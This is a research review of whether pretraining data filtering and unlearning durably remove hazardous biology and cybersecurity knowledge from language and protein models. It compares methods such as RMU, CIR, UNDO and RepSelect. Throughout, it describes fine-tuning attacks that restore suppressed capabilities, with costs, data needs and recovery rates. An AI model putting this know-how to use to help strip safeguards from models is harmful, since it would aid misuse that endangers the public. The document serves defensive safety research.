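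Running 10,000 steps costs little. O'Brien and colleagues reported that four attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the heaviest attacks takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that anyone who already has suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. For their own filtered models, which process protein sequences instead of text, recovery cost under $80. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the price for the models of O'Brien and colleagues at about $200.

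The difference between the estimates is not important. The models are small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the computation needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. If a model ten times larger needed the same number of tokens, the cost would be between $500 and $2,000. Larger models may need more tokens or fewer, which could change the cost a lot in either direction.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

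The reasoning behind filtering is that an attacker must teach a model whatever it never learned, which takes longer than uncovering something hidden. Rosati and colleagues asked whether this could be turned into a guarantee. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. If a developer filters out a dangerous dataset completely, the weights depend only on the other data, so the mutual information between the weights and the excluded dataset is zero. For unlearning, the corresponding quantity is the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. It is zero when no method of reading the representation can answer better than someone who has not seen the question.

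A guarantee would be a rule that takes the amount of information left in a model and returns a lower bound on the number of updates any attack in the family needs. Rosati and colleagues prove that no useful rule of this kind exists. Their proof starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. The settings $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ both multiply it by 6, so they give identical outputs and reveal the same information. But they learn at different speeds, because for a small step size, one update of gradient descent changes $ab$ by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 13 for the first setting and 37 for the second.

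Because the information is the same in both cases, the rule must return the same number for both, and that number has to be true of the faster one. In general, if $\gamma$ is the measure of information, $B$ the rule, and $T_g$ any rewriting of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, then

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_g \, \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A})$$

This matters only if recovery can be fast, so Rosati and colleagues construct a case where it is as fast as possible. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so it outputs zero for either input, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so a single update with a step size of 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes the model perfect. A rule that covers this model therefore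 cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one update when the output contains no information about the answer.

The case is extreme because the model has everything it needs except the value of one weight, but similar cases occur in practice. A language model trained without any weapons-relevant documents will have learned chemistry, undergraduate biology and how to read a scientific paper. None of that counts as information about the excluded documents, but it can make relearning quick. A developer who removed more than the dangerous part would be targeting this general knowledge.

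Rosati and colleagues also show the reverse, that recovery can take different amounts of time when the information is the same and is not zero. Their example is a model with a single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero and is also the model's output. It trains on $T$ examples with step size $\eta$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. One example is harmful and has the label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. All the others are safe and have the label 0. If the harmful example comes at position $i$, counting from zero, the final weight is

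$$\theta = c_i Y, \qquad c_i = \eta(1-\eta)^{T-i-1}$$

The harmful example moves the weight to $\eta Y$, and each safe example after it shrinks the weight by a factor of $1 - \eta$. However small the weight becomes, its sign gives away $Y$, so the model always retains exactly one bit of information about the harmful example. An attacker who then trains on the harmful example with step size $\gamma$ needs

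$$\tau_i^{\epsilon} = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c_i)^2/\epsilon\big)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

updates. (Here $\gamma$ is a step size, not the measure of information.) With ten training examples, $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, recovery takes 12 updates if the harmful example came last and 19 if it came first. A model that had never seen the harmful example would also need 19. In this toy case, burying the dangerous material under later training delays the attacker exactly as long as filtering it out, although the information is still in the weight. The delay comes entirely from the higher loss at the start of the attack. When Rosati and colleagues varied the position of the target data in the training of a small language model, recovery likewise tended to take longer the earlier that data had come.

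Rosati and colleagues then took a filtered and an unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues and rewrote the weights of each so that the same function was represented differently. They fine-tuned the original and rewritten versions on WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 held-out questions. The original unfiltered model reached 60.0 percent and the original filtered model 45.3 percent. Among the rewritten versions the ranking reversed, with the filtered model reaching 54.0 percent and the unfiltered one 42.7 percent. In their introduction, they conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once representation is taken into account, though they later restrict this conclusion to these runs and this budget.

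The restriction is necessary. The attack lasted 293 updates of four questions each, with three runs per version, and the results varied by four or five points between runs for three of the four versions. O'Brien and colleagues could reply that these results are weak evidence about an attack of 10,000 steps on scientific text. They could also point out that fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions teaches a model how to take the test, and that the filtered model in its original form could have reached its final score just by learning to pick the longest answer.

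Rosati and colleagues' own definition supports a further reply. Under it, recovery cost for a family of attacks depends on the fastest version of each model that an attacker can reach. Slowing down the unfiltered model is therefore irrelevant, because an attacker could undo the change. A fair comparison would use the fastest form of both models. Rosati and colleagues tried a faster form of only the filtered model, and it still finished six points behind the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap may be noise, but it does not show that filtering has lost its advantage.

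These objections do not refute the theorem. Knowing that a developer removed the data is not enough to infer the minimum effort needed to recover a capability, and measurements of that effort apply only to the attacks and representations tested. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down, but their result means that evidence for this has to come from experiments or from a theory of how the attack proceeds.

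### What the price of computation leaves out

An attacker who could reverse a safeguard for $50 of computing time would still need data to train the model on. O'Brien and colleagues believe that this data may become the main obstacle. They used a ready-made dataset from the WMDP project and, judging by what that project cost, estimate that gathering good data could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. A dangerous dataset would probably be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. But they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the results of training on it, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data is a meaningful bottleneck at all. The difficulty also depends on the field. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding data from their own figure because most of the relevant protein sequences are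 public.

The need for data can be an obstacle to an attacker only if the model lacks the knowledge. For TAR, harmless text was enough to recover the capability. This obstacle may be the strongest practical argument for filtering, and counting steps doesn't measure it. A defence that an attacker can reverse in 10,000 steps with any text from the internet is much weaker than one that takes 1,000 steps to reverse but requires documents that only specialists could collect.

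Skill is a separate barrier, and requiring more fine-tuning steps does not raise it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run several thousand. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might want to misuse a model cannot fine-tune one. According to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the skill barrier is likely to shrink as AI agents take over the engineering, leaving cost as the main barrier.

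The cost of recovering a capability also falls over time. The essay cites estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much hardware performance, and that better algorithms raise the combined gain to about 4.2 times. To keep the cost of recovery above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard released today would have to cost about $27,000 to reverse at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one. The cost of recovery also has an upper limit, because no attacker would pay more to retrain a suppressed model than to train an equivalent one from scratch, and the price of training from scratch is falling at the same rate.

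All these figures are for the first person to recover the capability. If that person posts the retrained weights online, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run the model, with no data, skill or computing budget for training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist that were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

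## The case for removing more than the dangerous part

If fine-tuning can cheaply undo a narrow removal, a developer might do better to remove a wider area around the target. The argument for doing so has six premises:

1. Dangerous and useful abilities share structure inside a model.
2. Precise removal leaves that structure in place, because the useful abilities depend on it.
3. What is left lets the model relearn the target domain quickly.
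4. Taking adjacent material away as well slows the relearning.
5. An attacker cannot cheaply put the adjacent material back.
6. The added cost to attackers is worth the lost usefulness.

The first three premises are reasons precise removal might fail, and the next two are reasons broad removal might do better. Premise 6 is about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and it only matters if the other five hold.

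### Evidence of shared structure

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests premise 1 more directly than measurements of damage can, because it varies the entanglement itself. The experiment used six language models of 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. For a share of training steps that differed between models, a technique called selective gradient masking steered what the model learned from biology articles into a reserved set of weights. Three standard unlearning methods then removed biology from each model. At the same level of forgetting, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects under two of the methods, and about three quarters as much under the third. The data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference came from the entanglement.

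This is good evidence for premise 1. The sharing also seems strongest close to the target. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the model's answers changed most after unlearning on the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forget set.

But the Wikipedia experiment also shows that developers can reduce entanglement, and a developer who can train a disentangled model has less reason to accept damage. Maiwald and colleagues point out that confining knowledge to a few weights also lets the developer delete those weights for the public release and keep a complete version for trusted users. Still, separating biology from the rest of Wikipedia in a small model is much easier than separating weapons-relevant virology from ordinary virology in a large one.

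### What precise removal leaves behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much of a capability can remain in a model whose outputs no longer show it. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

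A removal can have a precise effect on a model's outputs and still leave a great deal in the weights. The bilingual model could have kept Korean itself, without showing it in its outputs, or a general competence with language that makes Korean easier to learn. The argument for broad removal depends on the general competence. But the oracle, which had whatever competence English provides and no Korean, learned Korean slowly. In this experiment, then, the quick relearning came from remnants of Korean, and removing those would have been enough to prevent it without touching the English.

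How much survives also depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) predicted, before any unlearning, whether the unlearned model would answer a prompt correctly or make something up, based on how entangled the knowledge in the prompt was. The best predictions scored 0.834 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the correlation between entanglement and the model's behaviour changed sign from one unlearning method to another, so Premise 2 can't be a general law about entangled knowledge.

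Models trained on biological sequences instead of text provide better evidence for premise 3. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases. It also found that simple classifiers could detect signals of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses) in the pretrained models' internal representations. The models had apparently learned something relevant to the excluded material from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues raise the same possibility for language models, which can sometimes infer facts from hints scattered across their training data. CTRAP, a method that makes a model collapse if someone retrains it for harm, is also based on the idea that general ability makes relearning easy.

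A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues may also be relevant. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP biology documents to make them false, hoping that training on misinformation would make the truth harder to relearn. One version contained inconspicuous errors, and the other changed the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but fine-tuning the filtered models on them often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. False text should not teach a model the right answers, and the researchers suspect that its biological flavour was enough to help the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If they are right, adjacent material can restore a test score without restoring the capability, and the result supports premise 3 less than it first appears to.

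*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a rival explanation for why harmless text brings back unlearned knowledge. It argues that syntax is a hidden driver. If the form of the sentences matters more than their subject, a developer could delete all of ordinary virology and leave the main cause in place.

### Whole domains, niche topics and propensities

The most quoted evidence for premise 4 comes from Casper and colleagues' comparison of existing studies. They conclude that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards, but that filtering out niche scientific topics or simple propensities such as toxicity does not. None of the five studies they cite for this compares a broad and a narrow filter under otherwise equal conditions.

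They cite O'Brien and colleagues and Lee and colleagues on removing whole domains, but O'Brien and colleagues' filters did not remove all of biology. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning even though they still understood enough biology to use a relevant passage in the prompt. Casper therefore overstated the result when he said, in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

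O'Brien and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker filter, but the two differed only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of filtering more broadly. They regard the loss of harmless text as an engineering problem that better classifiers should reduce, not as something that makes dangerous capabilities harder to recover.

The study by Lee and colleagues bears less directly on the claim. Their target domains were Korean and arithmetic. They also ran a test on WMDP, but it applied unlearning to an existing model and did not filter any pretraining data.

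The evidence on niche topics comes from the Scale Labs study of biological models. Evo 2, a prominent filtered model of this kind, learns from genomes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Those genomes are a small part of genomics, but they cover every virus that infects people, so they are not really a narrower target than text about biological threats. The Scale Labs models also differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues in what they learn from and how researchers test them. Any of these differences could explain why the excluded knowledge came back faster.

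The other two studies filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently help against fine-tuning either. They speculate that a propensity, such as being rude or trying to comply with any request, requires no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are specific and come from a small share of the training documents. This explanation is plausible, and it does not involve the breadth of the filtering. An attacker can demonstrate rudeness with a few examples but has to supply thousands of facts to teach a model virology.

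A whole domain may take longer to relearn simply because it contains more material. If so, an attacker who needs only one dangerous part could skip the rest, and removing the rest would not slow the attacker down.

Narrow filters can still help. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, relative to chance performance, and preserved its useful abilities. They measured this before any attempt to recover the lost capabilities, so the result doesn't show whether a broader filter would have lasted longer. Casper and colleagues also mention a filter that did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain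 such differences.

Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that widespread damage slows relearning. Their method, UNDO, first suppresses the target domain by ordinary unlearning and then damages all the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move from their trained values. The damaged model then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs, in most cases until it has regained at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the retained domain. A larger $\alpha$ made the model relearn the target more slowly. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it needed 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

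On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, since they retrained the model on only 0.015 percent as much text as its original pretraining used. UNDO damages all the weights regardless of subject, but this damage is meant to be temporary, and the developer repairs it before release. If this works at scale, it would be a reason to scramble a model thoroughly and rebuild it, but not to release one without the virology that vaccine researchers need.

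### A test of breadth in protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and the University of Oxford, published the controlled comparison that the language-model studies lack. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from those around them. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filters were nested, so each one removed everything the narrower ones did and more:

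| Proteins removed from the training data | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Homologues are proteins with similar sequences, usually because they share an ancestor. More than four fifths of what the broadest filter removed was therefore nonviral proteins that resembled something viral. This is broad removal in the sense of premise 4. At 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues trained only the two broadest versions and an unfiltered model.

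They measured performance mainly by loss. If a model gives the correct amino acid a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$ nats, so a rise of one nat means the probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Guessing evenly among the 20 standard amino acids gives a loss of 3.0 nats.

At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173 nats, a 16 percent drop in the probability given to the correct amino acid. Removing the homologues too raised the loss by another 0.086 nats. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, or less than one percent in probability. The models also got worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly changed on non-viral ones.

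Broader filtering had a modest effect. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much. The clearest comparison is on proteins that both filters removed, because any difference there comes from the additional material. On those proteins, the broader filter added 0.098 nats for human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, 0.015 for viruses on those lists, and 0.007 for influenza A. Removing the homologues therefore added the least suppression for the viruses where suppression mattered most. A supporter of broad removal could answer that the effect grows with model size. Averaged over all the viral proteins tested, removing the homologues added 0.012 nats at 150 million parameters, 0.036 at 650 million and 0.086 at 3 billion.

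None of this made the suppression durable. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost between $47 and $79. At 650 million parameters and the same prices, recovery cost about $15 for the most expensive group of viral proteins, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria, and about $4 to $6 for the listed pathogens.

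The attacker's model also still worked after recovery. At 650 million parameters, the fine-tuning raised non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This was more than the filter had raised it, but much less than the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats in viral loss that the fine-tuning closed.

Broad removal did almost no collateral damage here and was still easy to reverse, which counts against premise 5. The way the models recovered counts against the argument even more. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the most heavily filtered models on the viral proteins alone, which were less than a fifth of what the filter had removed. They never restored the non-viral homologues, because the models did not need them to recover.

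A defender of broad removal could object that the filter was not broad enough. Over 95 percent of the proteins stayed in the training data, and the models' undiminished performance on non-viral proteins suggests that they kept the general structure they rely on. Fine-tuning results also support the objection. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral datasets, the figure was 33 percent. Training on permitted material thus restored part of the ability the filter had removed, as expected from premise 3. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove far more, and the model would presumably get worse at ordinary biology. The study is therefore evidence against broad removal that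 barely affects users, but it did not test removal that affects them seriously.

The study has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used a single architecture, and stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original models of this type trained for 500,000. The viral gap was still widening when they stopped. Recovery also took a larger share of the pretraining tokens as models grew, so filtering might become a more serious obstacle in much larger models. Finally, their tests measure skill at predicting viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

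### If the attacker does not have the data

The most obvious objection to the protein study is that it gave the attacker the removed data. That is realistic for public protein sequences, but Maiwald and colleagues find their results encouraging for cases where the data is hard to get. At 650 million parameters, filtering out some virus families had little effect on the others, which suggests that a model needs data from a family to predict its proteins well. If outsiders could not obtain that data, the suppression might last.

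This is a good argument for filtering, but not for broad filtering. If a model learns little about a missing virus family from related families, removing those too achieves little. An attacker also doesn't need all the removed data. When Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, performance on the other viruses recovered with about the same amount of fine-tuning.

The situation is similar for genome models. Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Maiwald and colleagues note that this improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities, though nobody can tell how complete the recovery was because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. GovAI concludes that filtering such models slows or deters attackers but does not block them, and expects language models to make the safeguard easier to remove.

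For language models, the reply has a different problem, because adjacent material is harmless by definition and most of it is easy to find. Precise filtering already forces the attacker to look for the rare, dangerous documents. Broad filtering only makes them collect material such as virology textbooks as well, so it mainly raises the attacker's computing costs.

That increase could be large if the attacker had to restore everything. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on that much text would cost around $6,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, compared with the roughly $50 they estimate for one of the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran. But $6,000 is close to the most an attacker would have to spend. In the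 protein models, the attacker could ignore most of what the filter had removed, and someone interested in a single pathogen could probably ignore most of biology.

Premise 5 would be more convincing if the adjacent material were scarce, such as unpublished laboratory protocols or a company's private experimental data. Removing it would then force an attacker to search harder for data as well as train for longer. But legitimate researchers would have just as much trouble replacing the material, and the model may have been their only practical way to use that knowledge.

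## The case that damage makes removal weaker

Critics of broad removal dispute its assumption that collateral damage makes a dangerous ability at least somewhat harder to recover. They argue that the damage may make no difference, or may even help an attacker. Dangerous and harmless abilities share structure that the model uses whenever it reads ordinary text. If a developer suppresses a dangerous ability by breaking that structure, almost any further training on ordinary text will push the weights towards repairing it, and the dangerous ability will come back along with the harmless ones. Changes to the parts specific to the dangerous ability should last longer, because training on ordinary text does little to reverse them. If this is right, collateral damage is a sign that the developer has changed the wrong part of the model.

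### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

When an unlearned model can answer virology questions after fine-tuning on virology, it may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it from the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger designed the experiment in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to separate these possibilities. They used facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. For example, learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help someone date other events.

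Researchers unlearned all the facts in a dataset, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. The fine-tuning data contained no information about those 157 facts, so any that the model recovered had been hidden by unlearning, not removed.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. Guessing accounts for only part of that figure. If the original model got 60 percent right, a model that had lost everything would still reach 42 percent of that score by guessing among four options, which is far below 88 percent.

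These results applied to models that had lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on retained questions. Deeb and Roger also tried stronger unlearning, to see whether the need to protect useful abilities had limited it. With RMU, they let accuracy on retained questions fall to 25 percent, and fine-tuning still restored most of the historical dates. The knowledge was still hidden rather than removed despite the extra damage, though this alone doesn't show that damage makes recovery easier.

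The exception was a dataset of invented names and birth years, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning before applying the unlearning methods. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent, so most of the information seems to have been removed. The facts' isolation from the rest of what the model knows probably does not explain this, because historical dates are nearly as isolated and were recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had added the birthdays only superficially. Tests on newly added facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts from pretraining.

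### What survived in 50 unlearning runs

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) proposes an explanation for this kind of recovery. Suppose a developer trains a model to make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is". The model could do this by losing the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". If it has lost the meaning of "capital", training it on other capitals will restore that meaning and make "Paris" likely again.

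To see how specific the unlearning was, Sondej and Yang calculated the weight changes that would unlearn the Paris fact in a small Llama model and compared them with the changes for other facts. By this measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as strongly as the Paris fact itself. The figure was only 16 percent for the Paris fact in Russian and around 8 percent for more distant facts. These percentages describe the similarity between weight changes, and Sondej and Yang did not test whether the model forgot the Madrid fact.

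*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a result that fits this account. Fine-tuning on text about the same people or things in a different format did not restore the unlearned answers, but fine-tuning on sentences of the same form about different people or things did. Even if syntax drives the recovery, syntax is also shared structure, and a model that can no longer handle a type of sentence can relearn it from any harmless example of that type.

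Sondej and Yang then carried out 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In each run they recorded the model's accuracy on those questions just before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent, and then continued unlearning. Afterwards they fine-tuned every model on other facts from the same domain. Accuracy rose again, usually reversing the unlearning done after the 0.1 percent mark, but it never exceeded its level at that mark.

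This is the most direct evidence that damage and fragility go together, but it is weaker than it looks. Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value at which the pattern held, so the same 50 runs can't also confirm it. All the runs used variants of their own method on one dataset. The harmless phase always came first, so the later changes may have been fragile because they came late, not because they did damage. Damaging some models early and others late could separate these explanations.

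Sondej and Yang also say that their threshold explains the results of Deeb and Roger, who they say allowed the loss on retained text to rise by 5 percent. Deeb and Roger actually allowed a 5 percent fall in accuracy, which is not comparable to a 5 percent rise in loss.

### How CIR strips out what facts have in common

CIR, the method Sondej and Yang developed, tries to prevent the damage instead of repairing it later. It works on the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that seem to store most factual knowledge. During training, the change to a module's weights is a sum of products:

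$$\Delta W \propto \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation entering the module at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the module's output, which indicates how changing the output would change the unlearning loss. If $a_t$ is nearly the same for thousands of sentences, the change will affect all of them. CIR therefore cleans both vectors before multiplying them:

1. It runs the forget set through the model and records the activations and gradients at each MLP module.
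2. It calculates their average and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. Directions that are prominent across many texts probably have little to do with any one fact.
3. It subtracts the part of each vector that lies along these common directions.
4. It multiplies the cleaned activations and gradients and uses the result to update the weights.
5. It recalculates the common directions after every pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

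For an activation $a$, with average direction $\hat m$ and principal components $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the third step is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{clean}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Sondej and Yang removed 24 principal components from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

A toy example shows why this helps. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first is large for any sentence about a capital, the second is specific to France, and the third is specific to Spain. The Paris sentence gives $(5,1,0)$ and the Madrid sentence gives $(5,0,1)$. Their cosine similarity is $25/26$, or 0.96, so an update aimed at one affects the other almost as much. Removing the first direction leaves $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.

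In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang unlearned the facts behind 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. Under the same limit, no rival method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let the rivals raise the loss by 3 percent. The strongest rival was Circuit Breakers, which O'Brien and colleagues had also used for comparison. After 100 passes of fine-tuning on facts not in the test, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best rival's in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity.

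These ratios are so large mainly because Circuit Breakers did almost nothing to lower accuracy after the attack. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so an 80-fold advantage means Circuit Breakers lowered biology accuracy by less than one point. When Sondej and Yang let CIR raise the loss by 1 percent, they gained little further resistance. Before the attack, the model still became less likely to produce the hazardous answers, so unlearning was continuing, but its effects did not last.

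The test involved few facts, and Sondej and Yang expect real protection to require orders of magnitude more. They also note that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material, and that building better ones would take experts a great deal of work. The test used only one type of attack, which trained the model on some facts and tested it on others. This is a good way to find hidden knowledge, but unlike O'Brien and colleagues' attack with 305 million tokens, it doesn't measure how long an attacker who has the missing documents would need to teach them to the model again.

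### Tests that vary the damage

A separate group, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR on the same model. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, the loss function Sondej and Yang had designed for CIR, which pushes a module's outputs away from their original direction. The results for biology, in percent correct, were:

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after the attack |
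|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | not reported |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |

With MLP Breaking, CIR prevented almost all the damage to general knowledge and kept accuracy after the attack close to chance, as its developers promised. With RMU, it also prevented nearly all the damage, but the hazardous knowledge came back almost as fully as before. Avoiding damage is therefore not enough to make suppression durable. RMU alone also did more damage than MLP Breaking alone but resisted the attack better, which contradicts a simple rule that more damage makes removal weaker.

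Xiao and colleagues offer a more precise explanation, which concerns where in a model's activations the changes lie. They found that an attack often reverses over 90 percent of the change along the most prominent directions, and much less along minor ones. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of a change that an attack of $T$ steps reverses is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

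where $\sigma^2$ is how much activations vary along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 90 percent of a change along one direction, it reverses only 2.3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Text that resembles the target varies along the prominent directions and gives the attack plenty to work with there.

They tested this by adding a step that keeps the unlearning loss away from the prominent directions. Adding this step to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered accuracy after the attack from 29.7 to 26.4 percent in biology and from 37.2 to 31.6 percent in cybersecurity. Excluding the same number of random directions left accuracy at 29.7 and 37.6 percent. MMLU scores were practically the same, so general damage cannot explain the difference made by the location of the change.

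*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what an attacker changes. It ranked 400 directions by how much activations on hazardous biology text varied along them. A fine-tuning attack put 34 percent of its weight changes in the top 50, and standard unlearning methods put 33 to 41 percent there. The top directions corresponded to common words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while lower-ranked ones responded to details such as a particular strain of rotavirus. The RepSelect method, the successor to CIR, put only about 6 percent of its changes in the top 50.

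In the biology test on Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave the correct hazardous answers an average probability per token of 16.8 percent after the attack. The figure was 3.8 percent with RepSelect and 14.8 percent with the best competing method at the same level of damage. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text from the web had almost no effect on the RepSelect model. An attack designed to exploit how RepSelect works was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning.

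However, another result in the same paper undermines the strict version of the 0.1 percent finding. Sondej and colleagues varied how far unlearning could push the model's predictions on Wikipedia text from the original ones. In this experiment, allowing more damage made the removal more resistant to attack. The probability of a hazardous answer after the attack was 7.7 percent at the tightest limit and 0.5 percent at the loosest, but MMLU fell sharply, from 71.3 percent in the original model to 49.4 percent.

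Some of that resistance may be useless to the developer. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning on WMDP and found that some recovered little only because the whole model had already collapsed. A model that has lost 22 points on MMLU has not collapsed completely, but it may be unlikely to give hazardous answers partly because it is less likely to answer anything correctly.

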